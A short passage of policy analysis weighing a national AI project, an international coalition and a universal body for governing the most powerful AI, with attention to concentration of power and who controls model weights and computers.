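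Someone trying to seize power through a single national project would have the fewest people to corrupt and the most force already available. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge in a footnote that governments have fewer checks on them than companies do, so pushing for a government-led project could itself make an extreme concentration of power more likely. This is a good reason to prefer a coalition, provided that the partners have real power over the model weights and the computers. If the strongest member has the sites, the staff and most of the votes, a coalition may differ little from a national project.

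A universal body would give every country some say, and it could stop one bloc from ruling the rest if its rules required broad agreement. But nobody would remain outside to oppose it, and dictatorships would share control of the world's strongest AI. Indians or Brazilians might still reasonably prefer it to a coalition, in which their governments would have almost no votes, no switch and no share of the key.
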